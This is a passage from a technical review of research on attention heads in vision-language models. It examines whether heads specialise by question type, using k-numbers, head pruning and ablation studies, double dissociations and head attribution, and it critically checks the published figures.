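For each head and question, Kervadec and colleagues computed the k-number, here the share of tokens that covers 90% of the head's attention. For nearly every question, attention was focused in some of the oracle's heads and close to uniform in others. A third group, which the researchers call "bimorph" heads, had focused attention for some questions and close to uniform attention for others. Bimorph heads appeared mostly in the oracle.

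They then sorted the questions by GQA's 54 functions and took the median k-number for each head and function. Attention was focused for most of the "choose" functions, which offer two alternatives, but spread out for "choose location" and "verify weather". Kervadec and colleagues conjecture that a head needs wide context to find a general property of a scene. The heads may also spread their attention because the weather isn't an object, so nothing in the list of objects is worth focusing on. We can't distinguish these explanations using the k-numbers.

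Nearly all the variation was in heads where words attend to other words or to objects. Most heads where objects attend to words or to other objects stayed close to uniform regardless of the function.

For a bimorph head, a large difference between medians may come from a small change in how often the head is focused. Suppose a head focuses on 2 of 36 objects for some questions and spreads over 30 for the rest. If it is focused on 55% of the questions for one function and 45% for another, the medians are 2 and 30, even though the head behaves almost the same way for both.

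The "choose color" example is more convincing because it shows whole distributions. In the third layer where words attend to objects, all four heads were bimorph across all questions. On questions that require choosing a colour, the first, second and fourth heads became focused and the third became uniform. (The running text describes these heads as attending from objects to words, but the figure's caption and the supplement both support words to objects.) In the ordinary model, the corresponding distributions were the same for "choose color" as for all questions.

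To compare behaviour across many heads, Kervadec and colleagues described each input by a list of 80 k-numbers, one for each head in the cross-modality layers. They projected these lists onto a plane with t-SNE, which tries to place similar lists close together. Functions of the same general kind, such as "choose" or "verify", formed clusters in the oracle but were much more mixed in the ordinary model. Kervadec and colleagues judged this by looking at the plots and did not measure how well the 80 numbers predict the function.

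GQA generates its questions from templates, so functions also differ in wording and length. Length alone probably doesn't explain the clusters. Both models received the same questions, so a purely arithmetical effect of length on the k-number should have produced clusters in both. Such an effect also couldn't make three heads in one layer more focused and the fourth less so. Wording is harder to rule out, since "choose" questions nearly always contain the word "or", and the oracle may have learned to use such cues more than the ordinary model did. The number of objects may also be a factor, because it varies from image to image in the oracle but is always 36 in the ordinary model.

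### Replacing attention with an average

A k-number describes the shape of a head's attention, not its target or its effect on the answer. Kervadec and colleagues therefore also "pruned" heads, by which they mean replacing a head's attention weights with equal weights for all tokens. The head still passes on information, but only an average. They did this for each kind of head in the oracle:

| Pruned heads | What attends to what | Heads of this kind in the model | Accuracy | Drop in points |
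|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 91.5% | |
| Language | words to words | 56 | 37.9% | 53.6 |
| Vision | objects to objects | 40 | 91.4% | 0.1 |
| Language reading vision | words to objects | 20 | 52.8% | 38.7 |
| Vision reading language | objects to words | 20 | 68.1% | 23.4 |

The head counts come from the architecture. Kervadec and colleagues don't say whether they pruned all 56 language heads or only the 20 inside the cross-modality layers. If they pruned all 56, then each head through which language tokens attend to vision matters more than each language head, since pruning 20 of them causes a 38.7-point drop.

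The paper calls the oracle resilient to pruning of both the vision heads and the vision-to-language heads. That is right for the vision heads, but pruning the vision-to-language heads causes a large drop, from 91.5% to 68.1%. Swapping the two cross-modal columns wouldn't make the claim correct, because the other figure is even lower. The labels also seem correct, since by the paper's definitions the 68.1% belongs to heads whose queries come from objects and whose keys and values come from words. The conference version and the preprint by Kervadec and colleagues give the same numbers.

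The loss is surprising given the k-numbers, since most heads in this group already had nearly uniform attention. Making a uniform head uniform changes nothing, so the loss must come from either a minority of focused heads or small departures from uniformity. An example from Jaunet and colleagues points to the first possibility. They asked a related model "Is the person wearing shorts?" In the first layer where objects attend to words, one head strongly linked the "shorts" box to the word "shorts" and boxes such as "woman" and "leg" to the word "person". When they pruned the four heads in that layer, attention in the following word-to-object layers became less focused and the answer changed from the correct "yes" to "no". This is only one question, but it shows how heads that look unimportant on average can help later layers match words to objects.

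Kervadec and colleagues conclude that most of the reasoning happens in the language vectors, with visual information flowing into them. The results broadly support this, but the flow in the other direction matters too. The model also predicts its answer from a marker token on the language side, so pruning the heads that feed the language vectors was bound to hurt performance.

In a second test, Kervadec and colleagues pruned increasingly large random sets of cross-modal heads and measured accuracy for different functions. The oracle kept most of its accuracy on "filter" and "choose" questions until they had pruned many heads. Accuracy on "verify" and "and" questions fell steeply much earlier. In the supplement, they add that accuracy also dropped sharply on "common" questions, which ask what two objects have in common, and that the word-to-word heads in the cross-modality layers were essential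 for these questions. In the ordinary model, the effect of pruning seemed unrelated to the function.

This supports some division of labour among the oracle's heads, but random pruning can't identify which heads serve which function. An early drop might also mean that a function depends on many heads rather than a few specialised ones. Answer formats also differ. "Verify" and "and" questions have yes/no answers, so their accuracy curves approach a different chance level from those of questions with many possible answers.

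### Starting from the oracle's weights

The oracle can't be used on ordinary photographs, because it needs human annotations. Kervadec and colleagues therefore copied its parameters into a new model that takes detector output, reinitialised the first visual layers to fit the new input, and continued training. They call this "oracle transfer".

| Training | Rare answers | Common answers | All GQA test questions |
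|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.9% | 49.5% | 52.4% |
| Oracle transfer | 48.5% | 55.5% | 56.8% |
| Baseline with LXMERT-style pre-training | 47.5% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| Oracle transfer with LXMERT-style pre-training | 48.3% | 55.2% | 57.8% |

Transfer improves accuracy substantially without large-scale pre-training and by about one point with it. On VQA v2, whose questions come from people rather than templates, transfer raised accuracy from 69.7% to 70.2% with pre-training. The gain depended heavily on continuing to train the full model. On GQA's validation set, retraining only the visual block matched the baseline's 61.7%, while retraining the full model reached 66.3%.

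The transferred model kept some of the oracle's attention behaviour. The heads from the "choose color" example were still bimorph, though with less clean distributions, and still depended on the function, though less strongly. In one image, the detector had mislabelled a fork as a knife. When the question mentioned a fork, a head in the transferred model still attended to that object, as the oracle's head did, but no head in the baseline's corresponding layer did.

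The gain in accuracy could come from something other than attention patterns that adapt to the question type, because the transfer copied nearly all the parameters, including the feed-forward networks and the value matrices. The transfer does show that two models with the same architecture can differ greatly in how much their heads respond to question type, so a label found in one model may not apply to the other.

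### One question at a time with VisQA

Jaunet and colleagues built VisQA alongside this study to examine individual questions. Users can view the small model's 136 heads, filter for those that link a chosen word to a chosen object, prune heads, and type in new questions to see how the answer changes.

The six experts who evaluated VisQA each spent about two hours with it and examined six image-question pairs with the model's answer hidden. They predicted whether the model would be right with about 75% accuracy, and its exact answer with 61% accuracy. When they judged that the model was exploiting a bias in the data, they were correct 75% of the time. Six people and six questions give at most 36 predictions of each kind, so an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 14 points even if we treat the predictions as independent. We also can't tell how much the attention patterns helped,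 because there was no comparison group that saw the images and questions without them.

The individual cases are more informative about question types. The model wrongly answered "yes" to "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?" for a picture with no knife, but answered "no" when the two nouns were swapped. The word "and" received little attention, although one might expect some heads to handle the logical "and". Nineteen heads focused on the word "both", and pruning them made the model answer correctly with the nouns in either order.

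Jaunet and colleagues then tried the same pruning on all 34 questions in their evaluation set that contained "and". Accuracy rose from 62% (21 correct answers) to 76% (26). So these heads responded to a particular word, and their focused attention on it apparently lowered accuracy on these questions. An analysis by question type could easily have labelled them "logic heads".

Jaunet and colleagues also asked "Is the train blue?" and "Is the train red?" about one image. In one head, the box around a blue train attended to the word "blue" but not to the word "red". The questions have the same length, grammar and type, so the difference reflects the match between the colour word and the object. This head might well have the same average k-number for both questions, in which case comparing question types would miss this difference.

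### Which words direct attention to the image?

Sikarwar and Kreiman (2022), in *On the Efficacy of Co-Attention Transformer Layers in Visual Question Answering*, tested the effect of question wording more systematically by removing or rearranging words. They studied ViLBERT, an encoder model with separate streams for words and image regions, using 1,374 image-question pairs for which people had clicked on parts of a blurred image to reveal what they needed to answer the question. For each of ViLBERT's six cross-modal layers, they averaged attention over the eight heads and all the words, then measured its rank correlation with a map of the regions people had revealed.

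Shuffling the words at random barely changed the correlation, which was 0.548 for "What color is the floor?" and 0.556 for "Is color floor what the?" Accuracy over the whole set, however, dropped from 76.57% to 60.2%. Word order therefore had little effect on ViLBERT's attention to the image, although it did affect the answers. With an unrelated question, accuracy fell to 10.8% and the correlation dropped considerably from the third layer onwards. The correlation stayed above chance because some regions attract attention regardless of the question.

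Next, they removed one part of speech at a time. Removing nouns reduced the correlation most, followed by removing prepositions and pronouns. Removing other parts of speech, including question words such as "who" and "where", had little effect.

This matters for labels based on VQA v2's question types, which are defined by opening words. If nouns direct attention to the image, a head may seem selective for "where" questions because they name different things from other questions, even if the head doesn't respond to the word "where". In the kitchen example, "What color is the apple?" and "What is to the left of the bowl?" differ in both type and the objects they name.

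The result has two limitations. Averaging over heads would hide a head that responds to question words if the other seven don't. Similarity to a human map can also stay the same even if the model's attention shifts, for example from one irrelevant region to another.

Work on newer models offers some support. *From Vision to Language (2026)* blocks attention from words to the image and records which kinds of word are most affected when the model chooses between a correct and a misleading caption. Nouns were consistently among the most affected across models and across spatial, causal and temporal items. The layers at which words took in visual information were more irregular for temporal items than for the other two, but this was less pronounced in English. Part of the apparent effect of reasoning type may therefore depend on the input language.

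### Question types in decoder models

Bi and colleagues gave counting questions to nine LLaVA-type models. Naming a specific object in the question increased some heads' attention to the image, but using a broad word such as "beings" or drawing a box around the relevant object in the image had little effect.

The extra attention could be a response to the specific noun, which would fit Sikarwar and Kreiman's finding about nouns, but the printed examples differ in more than the noun. "How many objects are there?" and "How many beings are there?" differ in only one word, while "How many people are in the picture?" is two words longer and mentions a picture. If the rest of the dataset follows these examples, the longer wording or the reference to a picture could also explain the extra attention. A question such as "How many people are there?" would separate the effect of the noun from the other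 two.

Differences between datasets are larger but harder to interpret. Bi and colleagues found that on the MMBench and POPE benchmarks, attention to the image and the model's emerging answer settled after the first few layers. On the counting questions, both kept changing through the middle layers. They suggest that counting requires the model to attend to the image twice, first to identify the marked object and then to find others like it. However, the datasets differ in task, answer format and images all at once. POPE, for example, consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, while the counting questions require a number.

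The heads involved also depend on the underlying language model. Bi and colleagues used attention and concentration together and found correlations above 0.8 between models in the same family and below 0.1 between families. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* reports that Qwen and Intern models attend more to text, while Gemma models attend more to the image. A label for head 12 in layer 30 of one LLaVA model should therefore not be expected to hold for a model built on a different language model.

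Bi and colleagues also removed groups of heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the 20 highest-scoring visual heads from the first third of the layers lowered accuracy on MMBench by 24.4 points, compared with 3.3 points for 20 random heads from the same layers. In the last third, the losses were 6.6 and 1.0 points. These figures are best treated as approximate, because the baseline accuracies that one table gives for LLaVA 1.6 appear almost unchanged under LLaVA 1.5 in another, and several results for different sets of heads agree to the second decimal place. The figures also cover whole benchmarks, so they show that early visual heads matter but not which questions they matter for.

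Selecting heads by their attention to the image can miss some that are important for a question type. *Counting Circuits (2026)* describes two groups of heads involved in counting. One group moves information from the image tokens to the text. The other, called "counting aggregation heads", pays little attention to the image, but its heads' outputs, when decoded into words, give numbers that closely match the model's final count. Bi and colleagues' attention scores would rank these aggregation heads low. Both groups come from an analysis of counting, so showing that they are specific to counting would require comparing them on other question types.

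Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) studied a broader set of question types in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They tested four LLaVA models on six groups of GQA questions, with an average of 920 questions per group, using only questions that the models answered correctly. They blocked attention between selected groups of tokens in selected layers and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Overall, general information about the image entered the question tokens in the lower layers, information about the relevant objects followed in the middle layers, and the result reached the last position in the higher layers.

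The experiment blocked all the heads in a layer together, so it can't attribute any of these steps to a particular head. But it suggests that Bi and colleagues could have missed effects of question type in the heads that bring visual information into the question tokens, because they measured attention only at the last position.

GQA classes "In which part of the image is the dog?" as an attribute question, because it treats a position within the image as a property of the object. A head selective for attribute questions might therefore respond more to position than to attributes such as colour, so it helps to check which questions each type contains.

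Some evidence also suggests that certain heads do much the same thing on many inputs. *Mind What Matters for Reasoning (2026)* reports that in each model it examined, a small number of heads consistently concentrate on the relevant part of the image. It supports this with example attention maps rather than a comparison by question type. If such heads are common, where they attend will change with every question, but how concentrated their attention is may hardly change.

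### Asking the same thing in different ways

The cleanest way to separate question type from content is to ask about the same fact in several forms. *Tinted Frames* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn each of about 10,000 GQA questions into open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice versions, keeping the image and the visual information needed the same.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of attention on the relevant object was 19% for open-ended questions, about 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple choice. On a second set of 300 questions about small details in high-resolution images, the share fell by roughly half and attention became more spread out. Attention was similar across the three versions of the questions in the early layers and diverged at around layers 12 to 22.

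These numbers come from attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much information from each image token reaches the output. Rollout merges the heads, so the change could come from a few heads that respond strongly to the form of the question or from many that respond slightly.

Length is unlikely to be the main cause. Multiple-choice questions are longer than the yes/no versions because they include the options, yet the shares are almost equal. Fan and colleagues also separated the question from instructions such as "Answer with Yes or No". Changing the form of the question produced about three times as much variation in attention as changing the instruction. But a yes/no question also contains a candidate answer. "Is the apple red?" gives the model a colour to check, while "What color is the apple?" requires it to find one. Whether this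 is a difference in wording or in task depends partly on how we define the terms.

This seriously complicates labels based on GQA's functions. "Verify color", "choose color" and "query color" concern the same property in different forms, and the form alone can change attention by a third or more. The direction of the change may also differ between models. In Kervadec and colleagues' oracle, "choose" questions tended to make heads more focused, while multiple choice made attention more diffuse in Qwen2.5-VL. The two studies used different measures and very different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the difference is a reason not to assume the 2021 result applies to current models.

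Translating a question is a stricter test of wording because it changes the words but keeps the form and content. *How VLMs Plan What's Next (2026)* asks "What shape is the green marker?" in English, German, French and Chinese, and the four versions differ in vocabulary, word order and number of tokens. It decodes the output of a set of "gaze heads" into scores for words and compares the scores between inputs. The similarity was 0.95 for the same image in two languages and 0.50 for two images in the same language, so the output of these heads depended much more on the image than on the words.

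The same approach could test how a head responds to question type. "What color is the cup?" and "What shape is the cup?" have the same length, grammar and main noun, and a researcher can ask both about the same photograph. If a head behaved differently on many such pairs, and also did so in other languages, there would be much better reason to call it a "colour head" than if it had been selected from averages over ordinary questions. None of the decoder studies described here makes that comparison for individual heads.

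## Which question types suffer when a head is removed?

Ablation can show whether a head that attends differently on counting questions also affects the model's answers to them. The result depends on what researchers replace the head with and how many questions of each type they have.

### Four ways to remove a head

In the kitchen example, a head added about 2.0 to the word "apple" along the direction for "red". The four common kinds of ablation would change that amount as follows (the figures for mean and random-sample ablation are invented):

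| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | "Red" added to "apple" |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.0 |
| Zero | nothing | 0 |
| Mean | the head's average output over many questions | 0.4 |
| Random-sample | the head's output on another question, picked at random | 2.4 if that image shows a fire engine, 0 if it shows a white wall |
| Uniform attention | the output the head would have if it attended equally to all regions | 1.0 |

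All four leave the other heads, the feed-forward networks and the token's existing vector in place, so the model may still answer "red" if one of these also supplies it.

Uniform attention, which Kervadec and colleagues used on GQA, is the mildest of the four methods here. The apple is one of three regions, so an even average still contains a third of its redness. A small effect under this method may therefore mean that the model relies on the head but not on which region the head attends to.

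Zero ablation removes the most and is the easiest to carry out. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace it to 2019, when researchers zeroed each of the 144 heads in BERT, a text model, and found that most contributed little. However, zero may be a value the head never produces. Suppose a head adds about 10 along some direction on every question, while the rest of the token's vector is 1 along the direction for "red". Transformers rescale vectors to a standard size in every layer, so zeroing this head would raise "red" from about a tenth of the rescaled vector that later layers receive to all of it, even though the head carries no information about colour. Accuracy might then fall because the model is in a state that never occurred in training.

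Mean ablation keeps the constant 10 and removes only what varies between questions, which is why Kadem and Zheng describe it as a partial remedy. But the mean can be unrealistic too. If a head outputs +5 for "yes" and −5 for "no", its mean is near 0, which it never outputs. Random-sample ablation always inserts a real output, but that output can push the model toward a wrong answer, as in the fire engine example, so researchers usually repeat it with several samples.

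The effect measured for each question type also depends on which questions the replacement comes from. If a head marks every counting question as a request for a number, averaging its output over counting questions preserves that mark, while averaging over all types mostly removes it. In TDIUC, an average over all types would also be weighted toward object presence questions, which make up 40% of the dataset.

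### Double dissociation

Suppose that removing head X lowers accuracy by 12 points on counting questions and by 1 point on colour questions. This difference is not enough to identify X as a counting head, because counting answers may be easier to disrupt. If the model scores "three" only slightly above "four", almost any disturbance can change its answer, whereas "red" may score far above every other colour. Removing an unrelated head might then produce the same pattern.

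A second head with the opposite effect makes this explanation much less likely. Neuropsychologists call the combination a double dissociation, and look for it in patients with different brain injuries. With invented numbers:

| | Counting | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 60% | 75% |
| Without head X | 48% | 74% |
| Without head Y | 59% | 63% |

Removing Y did not hurt counting questions more than colour questions, so counting is not simply the more fragile task. The two heads must contribute differently to the two question types.

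This still doesn't show that head X counts objects. It might separate overlapping objects, which matters for answering "How many cups are there?" but not for naming the colour of a single apple. The researcher also has to replicate the effects on new questions.

### Removing heads and layers from VisualBERT

*Chop Chop BERT*, by Gao and colleagues, applies ablation to all 12 of TDIUC's question types. The researchers took a VisualBERT model that had been pre-trained on COCO captions, fine-tuned it on TDIUC, and then disabled parts of it in three ways:

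- They zeroed one of the 144 heads at a time.
- They zeroed 11 of the 12 heads in a layer, leaving one.
- They skipped a whole layer, passing the output of the layer below straight to the layer above.

The third test also removes the layer's feed-forward network, so a large effect needn't come from its heads. The figures below are the largest changes for each type, with the layer in brackets:

| Type | Accuracy of the intact model | One head removed | One layer removed |
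|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 98.06% | −5.73% (4) | −41.89% (4) |
| Object presence | 95.18% | −0.79% (2) | −9.98% (4) |
| Scene | 93.15% | −0.36% (3) | −2.53% (4) |
| Subordinate object recognition | 86.59% | −0.61% (2) | −3.82% (4) |
| Sport | 95.12% | −0.36% (4) | −5.88% (4) |
| Colour | 72.66% | −3.09% (2) | −14.53% (5) |
| Sentiment | 65.14% | −4.36% (3) | −4.60% (3) |
| Counting | 55.49% | −7.09% (4) | −29.04% (4) |
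| Position | 27.00% | −1.87% (2) | −16.88% (4) |
| Other attributes | 51.37% | −3.58% (2) | −22.87% (6) |
| Activity | 46.46% | −5.46% (6) | −20.39% (5) |
| Utility | 30.41% | −11.54% (2) | −40.38% (5) |

The changes are relative to the original accuracy. Removing layer 4 lowers accuracy on counting questions by 29.04%, which is a fall of 16.1 percentage points, from 55.5% to 39.4%. Relative changes make losses look larger on question types where the model was already poor. Without layer 4, accuracy falls by 16.88% on position questions and only 7.86% on colour questions, but the loss in percentage points is smaller for position (4.6) than for colour (5.7).

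Removing a single head usually has little effect. Gao and colleagues list only the head with the largest effect for each question type and layer, yet 105 of the 132 entries for types other than utility are below 1%. Removing some heads raises accuracy. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* also reports that removing one head at a time barely changes the answer's score for most samples in newer models.

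Keeping only one head in a layer tests whether that head is enough. For sentiment, the best single head does at least as well as all 12 in every layer. For colour, no single head matches all 12 in any of the 12 layers, although the shortfall is only 0.01% in layer 9. In layer 4, counting loses 4.17% when only the best head remains, far less than the 29.04% it loses when the whole layer is removed. One head and the feed-forward network together therefore provide most of layer 4's benefit for counting. We can't tell how much of this is due to the feed-forward network, because none of the three tests removes all 12 heads and keeps the network.

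Oddly, removing one particular head from layer 4 hurts counting more (7.09%) than removing 11 heads and keeping only the best one (4.17%). The head removed in the first case may be the same one kept in the second, which would make it a specialist within its layer. However, the researchers observe that most heads in a layer have about the same influence when kept alone, which counts against this explanation. Zeroing one head might also unbalance the remaining 11 in a way that zeroing most of the layer doesn't.

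### A double dissociation in the published figures

Gao and colleagues don't look for double dissociations, but their layer results contain a clear one between counting and other attributes, such as the shape of a clock. Converted into accuracies:

| | Counting | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| Without layer 4 | 39.4% | 49.5% |
| Without layer 6 | 54.3% | 39.6% |

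Before the head is removed, the model is about equally good at both question types, and each type has thousands of test questions, so neither fragility nor chance is a good explanation for the difference.

Removing a single head in the same two layers has a similar but smaller effect. Removing one head in layer 4 lowers counting accuracy by 7.09% (3.9 points). The published figures are the largest changes for each layer, so removing any one head in layer 4 changes accuracy on other attributes by at most 1.52% (0.8 points). Removing one head in layer 6 lowers accuracy on other attributes by 2.54% (1.3 points), and no head in that layer changes counting accuracy by more than 0.34% (0.2 points).

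This is better evidence of specialisation than a single drop in accuracy, but "counting head" may still be too narrow a label for the head in layer 4. Removing a head in that layer also lowers accuracy on absurd questions by 5.73%, and it could be the same head. A head that detects whether the object in the question is present would help with both counting and absurd questions.

### Do harder questions need higher layers?

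The main claim of *Chop Chop BERT* is that simple questions need only the lower layers, while questions that require more reasoning also depend on higher ones. When the question types are listed from simple to complex, the layer results form a staircase, which the researchers call an "echelon shape", with higher layers becoming involved at each step down the list.

We can check the staircase by finding the highest layer whose removal costs a type at least 1% of its correct answers:

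| Highest layer that matters | Question types |
|---|---|
| 4 | absurd |
| 5 | object presence, scene, subordinate object recognition |
| 7 | sport, colour |
| 9 | position |
| 10 | counting |
| 12 | sentiment, other attributes, activity, utility |

There is a trend, though it is not perfectly regular. The most important layer for every question type is still between 3 and 6. Harder questions seem to involve later layers as well as the early ones, without the main processing moving upwards.

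The staircase may also have a simpler cause. The researchers' order runs roughly from the question types the model answers best to those it answers worst. Answers given with low confidence might change when any layer is disturbed, and measuring losses relative to a low starting accuracy makes them look larger. This can't explain everything, though, because removing layer 9 lowers accuracy by 7.6 points on activity questions and 0.6 on counting questions, while removing layer 4 lowers it by 3.6 on activity and 16.1 on counting. Activity questions do seem to rely more on a late layer. The evidence linking sentiment questions to layer 12 is weaker, a loss of only 1.69%, or seven answers.

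### Choosing layers for each question

The researchers also trained a small module to decide which layers to skip for each question. At each layer, the module computes 12 head scores from the marker token's vector and averages them into a layer score between 0 and 1. If the layer score is below a chosen threshold, the model skips that layer. Training rewarded correct answers and penalised high scores, and left VisualBERT's own parameters unchanged.

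| Threshold | Overall accuracy | Counting | Activity | Object presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.21% | 55.46% | 46.61% | 95.32% |
| 0.5 | 85.47% | 53.82% | 43.73% | 94.52% |
| 0.7 | 69.10% | 42.05% | 25.09% | 72.46% |
| Random half of the layers removed | 28.25% | 20.52% | 0.00% | 52.01% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model keeps 55.85% of its transformer parameters and probably loses about 0.7 points of overall accuracy. The paper lists the full model's overall accuracy as 86.51%, which would make the loss 1.04 points, but that model's accuracies on the 12 question types imply a figure close to 86.15%, so two digits were probably swapped. A loss of 0.7 points would also fit the abstract's claim of a loss below 1%.

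The scores broadly follow the staircase. Layer 12 has an average score of 0.001 for object presence and 0.64 for activity. Layer 1, however, averages about 0.45 for every type, so a threshold of 0.5 should remove it almost everywhere. Counting loses 7.57% when layer 1 alone is removed, but only 3.0% at this threshold, where other layers are removed as well. Unless the module treats the first layer differently, the effects of removing layers don't simply add up, and a layer can matter much less when others are missing too.

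### Six utility questions

Removing one head in layer 2 causes an 11.54% loss on utility questions, the largest single-head effect in the study. That head would be the best candidate for a specialist if the number of utility questions weren't so small.

The paper doesn't give that number, but we can work it out. Every single-head change for this type is a multiple of 1.92%, which is 1/52. The intact model therefore probably answered 52 utility questions correctly. Its accuracy was 30.41%, and 52/171 is 30.41%, so the test set probably contained 171 utility questions. (One entry elsewhere in the paper, a loss of 67.13% when only layer 6 remains, doesn't fit this pattern. But 35/52 is 67.31%, so this looks like another pair of swapped digits.)

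TDIUC's question counts support the estimate. Kafle and Kanan describe a 70/30 train-test split, which would put about 156 of the 521 utility questions in the test set. *Question Type Guided Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2018) reports actual sizes of 1,115,299 training questions and 538,543 test questions. The test share is thus 32.6%, or about 170 of the 521.

A fall of 11.54% is then 6/52, a net loss of six correct answers. Suppose that removing the head turned six right answers wrong and had no other effect on correctness. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way about 3% of the time. But this head had the largest effect of the 12 in its layer, and a Bonferroni correction for 12 heads raises the figure to 38%. The evidence is weaker if removing the head also turned some wrong answers right. With ten correct answers lost and four gained,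 the figure is 18% even before the Bonferroni correction.

Repeating the experiment with the same model and questions should result in the same six lost answers, but it is unclear whether the head would matter for other utility questions.

| Removed | Type | Relative loss | Net answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head in layer 2 | Utility | 11.54% | 6 |
| Layer 5 | Utility | 40.38% | 21 |
| One head in layer 3 | Sentiment | 4.36% | 18 |
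| Layer 3 | Sentiment | 4.60% | 19 |
| One head in layer 4 | Counting | 7.09% | about 2,100 |

The number for counting is based on the assumption that 32.6% of TDIUC's 164,762 counting questions are in the test set. With that many questions, the 7.09% loss on counting is much stronger evidence than the 11.54% loss on utility. The loss of 21 utility answers without layer 5 is also hard to attribute to chance. For sentiment, the same arithmetic gives 413 correct answers out of 634. Removing one head lowers sentiment accuracy almost as much as removing its whole layer, so this head is worth testing on more sentiment questions.

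### Removing heads from decoder models

Recent ablations of decoder models more often compare whole tasks than question types. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, compared question answering with captioning in PaliGemma-3B, a small open-weight model with 18 layers. They ranked heads by their average attention to image tokens and suppressed the highest-ranked ones. Another model, Gemma-3-12B, judged whether the outputs were accurate:

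| Heads removed | Questions judged accurate | Captions judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 83% |
| 5 | 72% | 81% |
| 10 | 72% | 78% |
| 20 | 68% | 66% |

Removing 20 of these heads reduced accuracy on captions. Accuracy on questions rose by four points and then returned to its starting level, so the results only partly support Shanbhag and colleagues' conclusion that removing the heads measurably reduces accuracy.

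The four-point rise is probably noise, because the experiments used 100 to 200 images. Four points is therefore four to eight answers, and the standard error of a 68% accuracy is 3.3 to 4.7 points. The 17-point fall for captions is too large to dismiss as noise, but the results include no comparison with randomly chosen heads, so removing any 20 heads might have hurt the captions just as much. Ranking by image attention is also a doubtful way to find important heads. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, blocking the image attention of the 100 heads that attend most to the image had no more specific effect than blocking that of random heads from the same layers.

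Even a reliable difference between captions and questions would be weak evidence about question types. The default prompt was "How many objects are in the image?", and Shanbhag and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically vary the type of question. They describe errors in which the model named a common object instead of the one shown. That would be a strange reply to a counting question, so they may have used other questions in this test.

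*Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) reports how altering groups of heads affects models on each of several benchmarks, including VQA v2, GQA and collections of questions about documents and charts. The models were most sensitive to changes in heads that attend mainly to text. However, benchmarks correspond only roughly to question types.

Two studies come closer to a double dissociation by selecting different heads for different tasks. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) used activation patching to rank heads in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 on two tasks: recognising an object, and localising it by giving the coordinates of a box around it. Zeroing either the localisation heads or the recognition heads sharply reduced localisation accuracy. Removing a similar number of heads with patching scores near zero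 had little effect.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the models first identify an object and then locate it. That is plausible, but their ablation measured only localisation. Without recognition accuracy after the same removals, we can't tell whether the localisation heads are specific to localisation. The top 50 heads for recognition and the top 50 for localisation also share 15 to 20 heads, depending on the model.

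Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, measured both tasks after both kinds of removal. They used photographs of pairs of objects, such as a mug to the left of a plate, and asked LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL either for the objects' coordinates or for the relation between them. Again they ranked heads by activation patching and then zeroed growing numbers of them:

| Heads removed | Effect on localisation | Effect on spatial relations |
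|---|---|---|
| Most important for localisation | fastest decline | strong decline |
| Most important for relations | slower decline | strongest decline |

Performance on each task drops most when that task's own heads are removed, as a double dissociation requires. But removing the localisation heads also considerably reduces performance on spatial relations, so the separation is only partial. Liu and colleagues attribute the overlap to a shared early stage that finds the objects, after which different heads handle coordinates and relations.

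Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the most informative of the models tested. It answered 96.1% of the relation questions correctly when given four options, while LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 24.8%, about chance. The ablation used an easier version with two options. The comparison heads were already known to have little effect under patching, which makes them a lenient control. Random heads from the same layers would be a stricter one.

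Labeling a head by the VQA question category that suffers when it is removed can be misleading. A head that locates a bowl may also be needed to answer "What is to the left of the bowl?", so a drop in accuracy on position questions after its removal would not by itself show that the head specializes in position.

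## Do heads follow the topic of the image?

Several decoder models rely on similar heads for images of similar objects. It is less clear that the heads follow the topic, because in most of these experiments the topic also determines the word the model has to produce. If the answer to every dog photograph is "dog", a head that matters for these photographs may be responding to the dog or helping to produce the word "dog".

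### Why removing one head shows little

The most detailed results come from *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues. They asked ten open-weight models "What is the main object in the image?" and requested a one-word answer. The models were two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, and four sizes of InternVL2.5. The main experiments used 200 COCO photographs, each with a single main object that the model had named correctly. Because the question was always the same, question type couldn't be confounded with image topic.

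They ablated heads by replacing the keys and values of the image tokens with averages over 100 COCO images, but kept those of the words. An ablated head can still carry information from word to word, but it no longer brings in anything specific to the photograph. They then measured the logit of the correct answer, which is the score a model gives to a word before it converts scores into probabilities, and rescaled it to be 1 in the intact model and 0 with every head ablated.

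Ablating one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B had little effect. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit. Redundancy would explain this. If two heads both contribute "dog", removing one still leaves the other's contribution.

### Head attribution

Kim and colleagues therefore ablated many heads at once and estimated each head's contribution statistically. They call the method head attribution. For each photograph, it works like this:

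1. Ablate a random 75% of the heads (768 of the 1,024 in LLaVA-1.5-7B).
2. Record the rescaled logit of the correct answer.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times with a new random selection each time.
4. Fit a linear formula to 80% of the runs.
5. Test the formula on the other 20%.

The formula is

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_{n} \theta_n x_n$$

where $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The coefficient $\theta_n$ is the head's estimated contribution.

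To see why this helps with redundancy, suppose that heads A and B each bring in enough information for the full logit. The logit is then 1 if at least one of them is intact and 0 otherwise. If each head is intact in a quarter of the runs, the best linear fit is $0.0625 + 0.75\,x_A + 0.75\,x_B$:

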